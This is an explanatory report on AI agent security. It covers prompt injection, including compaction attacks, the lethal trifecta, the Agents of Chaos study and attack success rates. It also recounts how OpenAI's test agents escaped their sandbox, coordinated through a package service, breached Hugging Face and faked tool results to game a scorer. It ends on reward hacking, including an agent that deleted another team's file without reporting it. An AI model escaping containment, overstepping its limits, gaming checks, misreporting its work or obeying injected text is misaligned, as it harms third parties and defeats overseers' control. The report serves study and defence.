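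Newer models solved part of the problem. When gpt-5.4-mini and gpt-5.5 wrote the summaries, they flagged the attacker's instruction as suspicious in 219 of the 220 summaries that kept the attacker's account number. But they rarely flagged false information that looked like ordinary data. In one test, the user gave the landlord's account number and asked what a notice said. The attacker had written the notice, which gave a different account number. After compaction, the user asked the agent to pay the rent. Policies based on the summary allowed a payment to the attacker's account in 91% of cases when one model wrote the policies and 59% when another did, while policies based on the user's own words never allowed it. An agent running on gpt-5.4-mini then paid the attacker in 33 of 80 runs.

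The paper proves that no improvement in the summarising model can fully solve this. Let p_L be the probability that the safeguard permits payment to the account in a genuine notice, and p_A the probability when an attacker wrote the notice. For any safeguard that sees only text, with no reliable record of who wrote it,

p_L − p_A ≤ TV(P_L, P_A)

P_L and P_A are the distributions of the text in the two cases. TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart they are on a scale from 0 to 1. If forged notices look exactly like genuine ones, the distance is zero, and a safeguard that accepts 90% of genuine notices will also accept 90% of forged ones.

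The proposed remedy gives the agent and the safeguard different inputs. The agent still reads the summary, while the safeguard receives only the user's messages, which the harness authenticates on arrival and copies word for word. With the remedy, no attack succeeded in 40 attacked runs where the agent read the summary, compared with seven without it. When the summary was delivered as a tool result, the agent completed 19 of the 40 tasks with the remedy and 18 without it, so the protection did not reduce the number of tasks completed in that test. An agent with the uncompacted history completed 27.

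This was a test on replayed benchmark sessions, and nobody has yet built the full remedy into a commercial harness. The remedy also cannot help a user who tells the agent to pay whatever account the notice gives. OpenAI made a similar but simpler change in October 2026, when the model that reviews Codex's actions began treating summaries as the assistant's words. The researchers planted a false user request in a stored summary and tested both versions. The old version approved 5 of 33 payments to the attacker, and the new one approved none. Sub-agents may need similar treatment, because Claude Code delivers the main agent's instructions to them as user messages.

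### Levels of autonomy

A developer also has to decide how closely a person oversees the agent. The person can approve each step, watch the agent and intervene when it goes wrong, or leave it to work alone. Many products let the user choose. Salesforce's *Permissions and Safety* lists three modes for Agentforce Vibes, an agent that edits files and runs commands. The strictest pauses for approval before every tool call, even one that only reads. The second automatically approves reading and certain commands but requires approval for file edits, and the third bypasses approval.

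Step-by-step approval works only if the person understands the steps. Claude Code at first let the model read files freely but asked the user before it changed a file, ran a command or used the network. Anthropic considered this workable because most users were developers, who could judge the commands. It did not expect the same of office workers, so its agent for them, Cowork, runs code inside a virtual machine that can reach only the folders the user has selected. Even experts tire of constant requests and start approving them by reflex.

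Experienced Claude Code users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often. They seem to have moved from approving each action to watching the agent work. Watching becomes harder as the agent's commands grow more complicated, and the Forum considers it impractical to review every output when many agents work in parallel.

Muse and Dots have different levels of autonomy for different actions. A separate agent called Sentinel checks each of Muse's actions and allows it, blocks it or refers it to the user. Muse asks before it sends an email or buys something, but goes ahead with lower-risk tasks that the user has already authorised. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives an example in which the agent notices that a television the user bought is now $300 cheaper, checks the shop's price-match policy and requests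 a refund once the user approves.

### Does a better model need fewer outside limits?

A better model needs less direction. If a shop's model reliably handles gift cards, the shop can delete the code that handled them step by step. That doesn't necessarily mean the shop can also remove its limit on refunds, even if the model will rarely get one wrong.

The expected loss from an agent's mistakes depends on their size as well as their frequency. Suppose a weak agent makes a bad refund once in 100 cases and can pay out at most £50. The shop loses at most 50p per case on average. A better agent makes one only once in 1,000 cases, but the shop has given it access to an account that holds £10,000. The average loss could now be as high as £10 per case, 20 times the earlier maximum.

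Developers give agents more access as models improve. Anthropic writes that it would once have refused outright to give Claude enough access to take down one of the company's internal services, but that a year later such access was routine. The company says that better training and safeguards have made failures less likely, but that the damage a failure could do keeps growing.

Better models also fail differently. According to Anthropic, weaker models are more likely to misread a situation and make obvious errors, while stronger ones are better at finding unexpected ways to reach a goal, often by getting around restrictions that nobody thought to write down. A limit may therefore fail with a stronger model if it worked before only because the weaker model never found the gap in it. *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026) summarises the NCSC's interim advice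 of August 2026. The NCSC warns that agents may discover flaws in the controls around them. It tells organisations to ask first how much autonomy a system needs, and not to rely only on the safeguards built into its model.

Limits outside the model can allow an agent more autonomy. Anthropic offers developers a ready-made container for Claude Code that restricts what the agent can reach, so it can run unattended, without approval for each action. The company also argues that an organisation can deploy an agent far more widely if it can only read a database than if it can also change it. Anthropic has restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview, but it expects to be able to release equally capable models more broadly as defenders secure critical systems and safeguards mature.

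## How can an outsider turn an agent against its owner?

An outsider can turn an agent against its owner by putting text where the agent will read it, such as in an email or on a web page. If the agent treats the text as an instruction, the outsider can use whatever access the owner has granted the agent. Security researchers call this prompt injection. The leading models of 2026 resist known versions far better than models did a year earlier, but they still fail sometimes. They are weakest against false claims they cannot check.

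### Why prompt injection works

A language model receives the developer's rules, the user's request and a stranger's email as one sequence of tokens. The harness can label each item with its source, as Codex does with roles, and training can teach the model to give some labels more weight. This makes the model less likely to follow instructions in the email, but it still might. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, writes that models follow any instructions that reach them, whether or not these came from their operator.

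Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an attack on databases. A website might build a database command by inserting a customer's name into a template. If the customer types part of a command instead of a name, the database may run it. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the customer's text separately, so the database never runs the text. Nobody has found an equally reliable way to separate instructions from other text inside a language model, partly because an agent often has to act on what it reads. If a user asks an agent to do what a colleague's email requests, the agent can't ignore all instructions in emails.

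The confused deputy, an older idea in computer security, describes the same kind of failure. Someone gives input to a program that has more authority than they do and tricks it into misusing that authority. For example, a program on a shared computer might be able to update billing records that ordinary users can't touch. If a user tells it to save a report under the billing file's name, it may overwrite the records. A mail agent misuses its authority in a similar way when a stranger's email leads it to forward private messages. The stranger needs no password, because the agent already has one and the mail server accepts it.

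An engineer can fix the billing program by making it check the user's own permissions before it writes to a file. The fix is harder for an agent because one action may depend on text from several people, and the harness may not know whose text led to the action.

### Direct and indirect injection

In direct injection, the person using the agent enters text meant to override the developer's instructions. For example, a customer might try to persuade a shop's refund agent to ignore the shop's policy. In indirect injection, the attacker puts the text in something the agent retrieves, such as a document or a tool's output, and the user may never see it. A company that offers an agent to the public has to worry about both, but for someone using their own agent honestly, the danger is indirect injection.

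Willison defines prompt injection more narrowly, as an attack that exploits the mixing of trusted and untrusted text. He uses "jailbreaking" for a user's attempts to make a model produce something its developer forbids. He warns that developers who confuse the two may dismiss prompt injection as the model vendor's problem. Prompt injection can make an agent give away its user's data, whereas the harm from a jailbroken chatbot may be embarrassment for its vendor.

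### The lethal trifecta

The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of an email from an unknown sender with hidden instructions. The user's email agent reads it, collects sensitive messages from the inbox and forwards them to the attacker. The attack works only because the agent has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can send data out. Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". The Forum suggests a limit on each part, and each limit makes the agent less useful:

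| What the attack needs | In the example | A limit that stops it | What the user loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrusted content | The agent reads mail from strangers | Process mail from trusted senders only | Help with mail from new contacts |
| Private data | The agent can read the whole inbox | Restrict which messages it can read | Searches of older or sensitive mail |
| A way to send data out | The agent can email anyone | Allow approved recipients only | Replies to new contacts |

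The third part, a way to send data out, is easy to overlook. Willison notes that an agent can do this by loading an image from an outside server or by showing the user a link to click. One connector for GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, had all three parts on its own. It could read public reports that anyone can file, open private code and publish changes.

Willison collected dozens of such cases in commercial products. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route an attacker could use to get data out. But a user who combines connectors from several vendors can recreate the trifecta, and no single vendor can then fix it.

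The trifecta tests only for data theft, so an agent can pass it and still be open to other attacks. A hijacked agent that cannot send data out could still delete the inbox or move every meeting to the wrong day.

An attacker may need to plant only false data, not an instruction, as with the forged rent notice in the compaction tests. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) planted false data that agents mistook for trusted data. An attacker could use this method to control the clicks of browser agents, including Anthropic's Claude in Chrome, and to run code on the user's machine through the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. A defence that only looks for commands hidden in data would probably miss such attacks. Choi and colleagues conclude that current agents do not isolate trusted data from untrusted data, which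 is a basic security principle.

### How one bad input can persist and spread

Memory poisoning lets an attack outlast the session in which it began. Suppose a forged email leads the calendar agent to record the attacker's email address as Maria's. The user deletes the email, but a month later the agent still sends Maria's invitations to the attacker. Checking that month's mail won't reveal the cause.

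A compromised tool can run malicious code, like any other compromised software, and it can also inject instructions, because its output goes straight into the model's context. An agent that never opens a stranger's email might still ask an outside service for a weather forecast, and whoever controls that service can put instructions in the reply. Some developers therefore offer directories of vetted tools, but most also let users add their own.

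Besides a sub-agent's report, messages and shared files can carry bad input from one agent to another.

### Agents of Chaos

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents behave when many people can talk to them. The study ran six agents on OpenClaw, an open-source harness, four using the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 and two using Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had an owner, its own virtual machine, an email account, long-term memory and unrestricted shell access. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers tried to make the agents fail, mostly through email or the chat service Discord.

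The agents obeyed most requests that did not look harmful, whoever made them. Non-owners got them to run commands, list files and transfer data. One researcher claimed to be in a hurry and got an agent to hand over the senders and subjects of 124 emails, then the full text of nine. Another agent refused to reveal a Social Security number contained in an email. When the researcher asked for the whole email, the agent disclosed the number along with bank and medical details. The refusal seems to have depended on the wording of the request, since both requests would have revealed the number.

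An impostor also took over an agent by changing a Discord display name to match the owner's. The agent refused at first, in a channel where it had already dealt with this person, because it compared the accounts' fixed ID numbers. In a new private channel, it had no record of that exchange and accepted the impostor as its owner. The impostor then got the agent to delete its memory files and reassign administrative access. Shapira and colleagues note that giving the agent the owner's ID number would partly fix this on Discord, but an agent that works across many services may have no single fixed ID to check.

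In the attack that lasted longest, a researcher who did not own the agent Ash got it to help write a "constitution" for its Discord server and save a link to the document in its memory. The document was on an outside website, where the researcher could edit it at any time. After later edits, Ash tried to make other agents shut down, removed people from the server and sent emails without permission. It also gave the link to another agent unprompted, which extended the researcher's influence to that agent. Ash had stored only the link, so an inspection of its memory files would not have shown the malicious rules.

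The agents also resisted many attacks. They refused commands hidden in encoded text and in an image, and one rejected more than 14 variations of fake administrator tags. An agent called Doug warned another, Mira, that a researcher's requests for files looked like social engineering, and Mira agreed to stop complying. The agents generally did better against text that looked like an attack than against people who sounded like colleagues.

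The researchers set out to show that such failures could happen and did not estimate how often they do. They also gave the agents more freedom than a careful company would. A harness with separate permissions for owners and strangers would have prevented some of the failures, whatever the model did.

### Why small failure rates matter

An attacker can usually try more than once. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so the chance of at least one success is

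1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A 1% success rate sounds low, but over 100 attempts it gives the attacker about a 63% chance of getting through.

Real attempts are not independent, so the formula can greatly overestimate an attacker's chance of success. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a test by the security company Gray Swan in which a single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time. From that rate, the formula predicts a 38% chance of at least one success in ten attempts and over 99% in 100, but the measured rates were 33.6% and 63%. This is probably because some situations are much harder to attack than others, so repeated attempts on a hard one keep failing.

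The success of attacks on the next version, Claude Opus 4.6, depended heavily on the setting. According to VentureBeat, all 200 attempts failed in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate rose to 78.6% by the 200th attempt.

The formula can also underestimate the danger, because it assumes the attacker learns nothing from failure. And an attacker who sends the same email to many people's agents needs only a few of them to fall for it.

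### Attack success rates in 2026

Two benchmarks from 2024, AgentDojo and InjecAgent, plant malicious text in tool results and typically count how often the agent then makes a forbidden tool call. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that OpenAI dropped two of its older tests for such injections because recent models scored too well for the tests to be useful.

OpenAI now uses attacks generated by GPT-Red, a model it trained to find weaknesses in other models. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports the results for the GPT-5.6 models, and the Astra card reports the results for their successor. VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* report Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

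| Indirect injection test | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan, at least one success in 15 attempts | GPT-5.6 Sol: 27.0% | GPT-6 Astra: 8.5% |
| Gray Swan, success after 15 attempts | Claude Opus 4.8: 5.5% | Claude Opus 5: 2.0% |
| OpenAI's GPT-Red, average success rate | GPT-5.6 Sol: 3.77% | GPT-6 Astra: 0.21% |
| Anthropic's browser tests | Claude Opus 4.8: 31.5% per attempt without safeguards, 0.5% with them | Claude Opus 5: 0% across 129 scenarios |

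The Gray Swan figures for the two companies may not come from the same set of attacks, so comparing models from the same company is more reliable. Direct injection now succeeds even less often in OpenAI's tests, where Astra resisted 99.99% of attempts to override its instructions.

Even the best of these results doesn't rule out successful attacks. With no successes in 129 scenarios, the attacks' true success rate could still be as high as about 2%, at the 95% confidence level. If Astra's 0.21% rate held for real emails, an attacker who wrote to a million such agents could expect about 2,100 successes. Real attacks may be harder or easier than GPT-Red's, so this figure only indicates the rough scale.

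### Will agents always fall for prompt injection?

*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) argues that separating instructions from data cannot solve prompt injection. Suppose an email asks for a travel refund and says the department head approved it. An agent that handles refunds should issue the refund if the claim is true and refuse if it is false, but the text is the same in both cases and contains no hidden command to detect. An agent that ignored every claim in an email would not be fooled by a false one, but it would also ignore genuine approvals.

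Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian draw on contextual integrity, a theory of privacy by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. It holds that whether sharing information is appropriate depends on who sends it, who receives it, whom it is about, what kind of information it is and on what authority it is shared. They apply the same five questions to an agent's actions. An attacker can answer any of these questions with a lie that would make the action appropriate if it were true.

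The formal version uses the same reasoning as the proof about forged notices in the compaction study. If an agent cannot tell a genuine request from a forgery after every check available to it, it must act on both with the same probability. A better model therefore cannot reduce both successful attacks and wrongful refusals.

One experiment tested how easily an attacker can create such a situation, using an email assistant running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The user had authorised the assistant only to read and summarise mail, and an attack counted as successful if it made the assistant send an email. A second copy of the model wrote the attacks and revised them after each failure, for up to 15 rounds in each of three series. Attacks eventually succeeded in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, compared with under 1% for unrevised emails. Most often, the assistant accepted a forged message as the user's own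 because it could not check who wrote it.

The best of these emails also worked unchanged on other companies' models, in 63.3% of cases on GPT-5.4 and 92.6% on Gemini 3 Pro. The attacking model could read the assistant's system prompt, which a real attacker might not be able to do. Still, the gap between 1% and 97% on the same model is a reason to distrust any low score from a fixed set of attacks.

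Some failures involved no attacker. In another test, a colleague's email asked the agent to do a permitted task and also to send an outsider a message that nobody had approved. GPT-5.2 sent the unapproved message in 65% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user stated that outside messages needed approval, GPT-5.2's rate fell to 12% and the other two models never sent the message.

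The best reply is that the theorem, as the paper acknowledges, does not show that a forgery will always look identical to a genuine request. Whether the two look identical depends on what the agent can check. It could look up the refund in the company's approval records, verify a digital signature or ask the user. A human assistant can't recognise a perfect forgery from its text either, which is why companies require a second check on large payments. Developers can also build systems that block an unauthorised payment whatever the model decides.

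This reply works well for refunds, where the agent can easily check a claim against a record. It works less well for an agent that deals with strangers all day while its owner is asleep, because few of the claims it meets will have a record to check against, and waking the owner for each one would defeat the agent's purpose. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian accept that defences are worthwhile, and their argument is strongest against full autonomy. Their proof does not fully support the word "always" in their title.

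### Have more capable models resisted better?

*Your AI, My Shell* (2025), a study of attacks on AI coding editors, cited earlier research suggesting that larger and more advanced models might be more vulnerable. This could be because models that are better at following instructions are also better at following an attacker's instructions.

The 2026 results mostly show the opposite, with each newer model in the table doing better than the one before it. In Anthropic's browser tests without safeguards, attacks succeeded in 50.7% of attempts against Claude Sonnet 4.6, 31.5% against Opus 4.8, and 5.9% against Claude Mythos Preview. In September 2026, Anthropic described Mythos Preview's successor, Mythos 5.1, as its most robust model to date on an outside test of indirect prompt injection.

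Whether greater capability caused the improvement is less clear. OpenAI credits training against GPT-Red's attacks for Astra's resistance. Results for its three GPT-5.6 models suggest that capability alone does not help much. Sol scored highest of the three on OpenAI's health benchmarks for professionals, but indirect attacks succeeded slightly more often against Sol (3.77%) than against Terra (3.32%) or Luna (2.94%). Extra reasoning did not help Opus 4.8 either. With safeguards on, attacks on its browser agent succeeded 0.5% of the time with extra reasoning and never without it.

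The improvement also varies by type of attack. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on Anthropic's system card, reports that Mythos 5.1 resists indirect injection better than earlier models but is relatively prone to accepting claims of authorisation that it cannot verify. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian expect attacks that use such claims to become more common as models learn to recognise the familiar ones.

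## What happened when OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They ran code on 41 production workers, the server processes that handle Hugging Face's datasets, and copied four private code repositories. Nobody had told them to attack the company. OpenAI had seen warning signs since May but let the testing continue.

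### The test

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks. In each task, an agent must retrieve a flag by exploiting a specified vulnerability in a program. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) cites an estimate by the benchmark's creators that 30–40% of the programs cannot be exploited in the intended way. The three investigators, from METR and the non-profit Redwood Research, investigated the incident from OpenAI's offices.

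OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that normally stop its models from doing high-risk hacking, because it wanted to measure the models' full hacking ability. Safety therefore depended on the test environment. Each agent ran in its own sandbox with no direct internet access. But agents often need to install software packages, so OpenAI let them use Artifactory, a JFrog package service that OpenAI ran on its own network. Artifactory downloaded packages from the internet and kept copies for the agents, so every sandbox could reach a service that was connected to the internet.

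Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 95% of the agents involved in the break-in ran on an unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

### The warnings

The first signs came during training, according to the technical report OpenAI published in August 2026. On 8 May, OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent an impossible task, which was to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive that it could not reach. The agent tried and failed to get internet access through Artifactory, but the attempt left a file there. Four days later, another agent deliberately left a note in Artifactory asking other agents for a file it needed.

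Other agents found notes like this and added their own, and Artifactory became a message board for agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart. The agents could share notes there without exploiting a flaw because OpenAI had given them all the same credentials for the service. By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet, partly with information from the board. Around the same time, a team inside OpenAI noticed the messages and the forbidden internet access. The leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the board in early July.

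On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator access to Artifactory. A security tool raised an alert the next day because something was scanning OpenAI's internal network. Responders traced the activity to the run and found that the agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and reach other systems. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run, and the agents kept their access for another week.

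The agents' heavy use of Artifactory caused an outage late on 4 July. Responders investigated the next day and found an unauthorised user account and other evidence that the agents had taken over the service. The responders took Artifactory offline, revoked the agents' credentials and built a replacement service. They also blocked the flaw that had given the agents administrator access and stopped giving new runs the shared credential. Testing resumed on 7 July.

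The rebuild erased the agents' messages but not what the research model had learned. OpenAI had trained that model during the weeks when the message board and internet access were available, and later found that training had reinforced improvised communication between agents. On 8 July, the model's agents restored the message board by finding a different way to leave messages in the new Artifactory.

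### The break-in

Agents reached the public internet just after midnight on 8 July, less than two days after the rebuilt service came online. On 9 July, two agents gained full control of the virtual machines that contained their sandboxes. One then tried to connect to the internet directly. When OpenAI's network controls blocked it, it got out through Artifactory, using a flaw that neither OpenAI nor JFrog knew about.

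The agents guessed that Hugging Face might have material related to their tasks. On 10 July, one of them found the credentials of 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset, checked that they worked and posted them on the board. The next day, agents exploited flaws in how Hugging Face processes datasets, first to read credentials from its production workers and later to run their own commands. In under 13 hours, they went from running code on one worker to having administrator-level access across several server clusters. They also took credentials for Hugging Face's cloud accounts, private network and internal messaging. Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July.

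Hugging Face had discovered the attack without OpenAI's help. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, says that an AI system for sorting security alerts first flagged the intrusion. Hugging Face then used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, which took hours instead of the usual days. It found unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets. It could tell that the attacker was a system of AI agents, but not which model they ran on.

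When Hugging Face first sent the attack records to commercial AI models for analysis, the providers' misuse filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. This delayed the analysis, and the company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it could run on its own machines. OpenAI had turned off similar filters for the agents that carried out the attack.

OpenAI read Hugging Face's announcement and contacted the company on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its data was affected. Meanwhile, OpenAI's agents had turned back to OpenAI's own systems. On 19 July, 11 days after reaching the internet and six days after Hugging Face had locked them out, the agents gained administrator access to a research cluster. That day, a security tool flagged unusual use of Artifactory credentials.

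On 20 July, OpenAI's investigators found a set of Hugging Face credentials in files the agents had stored on another service and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that this is how OpenAI learned it was responsible, because Hugging Face had already revoked credentials from this set while responding to the attack.

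OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July. In that first statement, OpenAI (2026) described the test environment as "highly isolated" and did not mention the earlier warnings. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, asked OpenAI four days later to release the details of the hack for others to study. He also asked for $100 million of computing power to build cyber defences. OpenAI gave a fuller timeline at a security conference in early August, then published its technical report on 26 August.

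### What the agents were trying to do

OpenAI at first said the agents had broken in to get the test answers. Wijk and colleagues came to a different conclusion after examining about 1,300 agent transcripts, including the reasoning the models wrote before acting, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. About 1,200 agents had used the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

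Within hours of setting up the new board, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task. But they had read in the paper describing ExploitGym that the scorer would also check whether they had used the intended vulnerability. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked so that they could fool it.

OpenAI's version of the test did not make that check, so the agents could have received full marks by submitting the flags they already had. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a shorter account for general readers, OpenAI agrees that the attack did not improve the agents' scores.

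Many of the agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One hesitated for this reason, then went ahead when another agent posted "GO" on the board. Others refused to take part, and some tried to stop the transfer of private data. But over 90% of the 533 agents already established on the board when the attack began soon joined the attack. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical review, told Fortune (2026) that the attacking agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had been fairly cautious as it mapped out what it could do.

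The agents also tried to falsify the records of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues found faked tool results in at least 96 transcripts. All were small tests, and the agents' reasoning suggests that they wanted to deceive the automated scorer, not human investigators. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. That claim and the investigators' finding can both be true only if the graders and monitors read a different record from the transcripts that OpenAI gave the investigators. Neither report explains this, though it matters because OpenAI plans to rely more on monitoring.

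The outside investigation had other limits. OpenAI chose which dates it covered and could remove non-public information from the report, although the investigators say they disclosed any important removal. They had six days and far too much material to read, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, for most of the analysis. They could not rule out that it had misled them. They also did not assess the warnings in May, OpenAI's safeguards or its response, so the public has only OpenAI's account of these.

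### Why the controls failed

Each of OpenAI's controls depended on an assumption that turned out to be wrong:

| Control | Assumption | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Shared credentials | Agents would use them only to install packages | Agents used them to exchange messages and later to gain administrator access |
| Package service | Agents that used Artifactory would not need the internet and could not reach it | Agents exploited unknown flaws in Artifactory to use its internet connection |
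| Network rules | Blocking a sandbox's own connections would keep the agent offline | The rules blocked direct connections but allowed traffic to Artifactory |
| Monitoring | Security alerts would be enough for these tests | The tools that monitor models' reasoning were not running, and no alert led OpenAI to the attack before 19 July |
| Escalation | Staff who saw a problem would recognise how serious it was and tell the right people | Separate groups saw parts of the problem, and the tests continued |

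The package service, Artifactory, was the most serious technical weakness because the other controls depended on it. The network rules worked as designed when they blocked an agent on 9 July, but they treated Artifactory as a safe destination even after agents could control it. OpenAI could not have patched flaws it did not know about, but it could have cut off Artifactory's own internet access, for example by loading approved packages in advance. That would have slowed research. After the incident, OpenAI removed Artifactory from the test environment.

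Replacing the shared credential was sensible but did not solve the problem. The rebuilt Artifactory still accepted some requests from agents that had not logged in, which let them start a new message board. The service also did not keep its users' activity separate, so an agent could notice others at work before any of them left a message.

The failure to escalate was easier to avoid. One team saw the message board and the internet access in May, and the people who responded to the June alert also saw the board. But the people leading the July response treated the incident mainly as a compromised package service. They repaired the service, then let the same kind of agents resume the same kind of tasks. OpenAI now says that some of the early signals "should have triggered an earlier response".

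### Would OpenAI's usual safeguards have caught it?

OpenAI says that the safeguards in its commercial products would have detected the behaviour. It bases this on tests it ran after the incident:

- Its misuse classifiers would have flagged the agents' work on ExploitGym as unsafe.
- With the standard instructions and harness from Codex, the models' tendency to attack systems outside their task could fall to less than 1% of its earlier level.
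- The model that reviews Codex's actions would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run that OpenAI tested.
- The system that now monitors models' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

The classifier result is the least informative. ExploitGym tests whether agents can exploit software, so a classifier meant to block hacking should flag them even when they do what the test requires. Blocking them would have stopped the attack, but by making the test impossible to run.

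The reduction in attacks on outside systems is more impressive, but OpenAI calls the result preliminary. If the same reduction had applied to the 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face, about seven would still have attacked. Seven agents might never have organised into a group, but one successful agent can share its method with all the others, as happened several times in July.

The claim about monitoring refers to a system that OpenAI improved after the incident, when it already knew what to look for. The system may do less well against an attack that looks different. OpenAI's staff might also not have acted on its alert, since they let the run continue after an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in.

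### OpenAI's lessons and plan

OpenAI concludes that no single control is fully reliable against agents that can find unknown flaws. It recommends several independent controls for each purpose, so that an agent has to defeat all of them. It also recommends constant testing by friendly AI agents, because a small configuration mistake can open a new gap at any time. OpenAI expects criminals to deliberately use groups of agents like those that broke into Hugging Face.

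The company also found that impossible tasks had contributed to the incident. Its models had never solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks before then. These tasks made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board. Agents allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to join the board.

The first of the four parts of OpenAI's plan is containment. Agents in high-risk tests must now run inside virtual machines, with two separate layers of network controls and no route to the internet, even through another service. The one exception is that some tests can still use a service that supplies stored copies of internet content. That service has a similar role to Artifactory's, so the new design depends partly on how well OpenAI protects it.

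The second part is monitoring the models' reasoning, which OpenAI now requires in all training and tests where a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a worrying action. For the most severe alerts, responders must pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. A rule like this would have stopped the run on 27 June if it had covered that alert, because the alert was genuine. A pause within an hour would also have been soon enough to interrupt the Hugging Face attack, which took most of a day to spread. Faster agents may leave less time, and OpenAI is working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody responds.

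For the third part, alignment, OpenAI is changing its training to reward agents for recognising a broken task and asking for help or stopping. It is also training them to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents, and setting thresholds for when it must intervene over bad behaviour during training.

The last part of the plan, incident response, addresses the confusion from May to July. New rules will specify which behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must respond, and who can stop a test or approve its restart. This part probably takes the fewest resources, and it might have prevented the break-in even if the technical weaknesses had remained.

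In August, OpenAI said much of this work was still in progress. It had paused some training of its newest models while it improved security, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

### Did the agents go "rogue"?

News organisations soon settled on the word "rogue", as in NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*. *The OpenAI “rogue AI” that wasn’t*, by ndurner, lists several similar headlines and cites an objection to the coverage from Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute. The experts in Live Science's *No, OpenAI's models didn't go 'rogue' when they broke into Hugging Face* also reject the word, saying the models were pursuing the goal people had given them, but in ways nobody had anticipated.

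Cal Newport, a computer scientist, goes further, arguing that systems in ExploitGym are designed to evade internet restrictions and hack into servers, and that the real issue was OpenAI's sloppiness. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* takes the opposite view and complains that few people seem ready to acknowledge what the attack implies.

The evidence published in August supports Newport's criticism of OpenAI more than his description of the task. The agents had instructions to use one specified vulnerability in one program. Hugging Face was not a target, and many agents noted that attacking it was out of scope, so they had reason to think the attack was forbidden.

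"Overreach" describes the behaviour better than "rogue" because it does not imply that the agents had a hostile purpose. "Rogue" can also suggest that they had turned against people or had aims of their own. There is little sign of that, since most of them were trying to pass a test. Not all of them were just pursuing their assigned goal, though. Some stopped working on their own tasks to help the group, and a few risked failing so that others could learn how to cheat.

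Calling the agents "rogue" can also shift blame away from OpenAI by making the incident sound like something that happened to the company. OpenAI built the agents, chose the test and decided to restart it. The AI researcher Stephen Casper told Scientific American that the test appeared to be "not particularly well sandboxed and not particularly well monitored". Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, said of OpenAI's duty as the developer, "You have to be able to contain it."

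## Why do agents exceed their instructions, and how often?

Agents exceed their instructions mostly because they can sometimes finish a task by a forbidden route when the permitted routes fail. How often this happens depends heavily on the model and the test. In the main measurements of 2026, rates for individual models range from zero to 62.8%.

### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend. Reinforcement learning can encourage it, because a developer can reward only what the scorer detects. Suppose an honest attempt at a programming task passes the scorer's checks 20% of the time, while tampering with the checks works 60% of the time. If the scorer does not detect the tampering, the model is rewarded three times as often for tampering as for an honest attempt, so training makes it more likely to tamper. On an impossible task,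 honest attempts always fail, so every reward the model receives reinforces reward hacking.

Some shortcuts harm somebody else without tampering with the scorer. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a Gray Swan test in which an agent had to free up space in a shared store of build files. The agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it.

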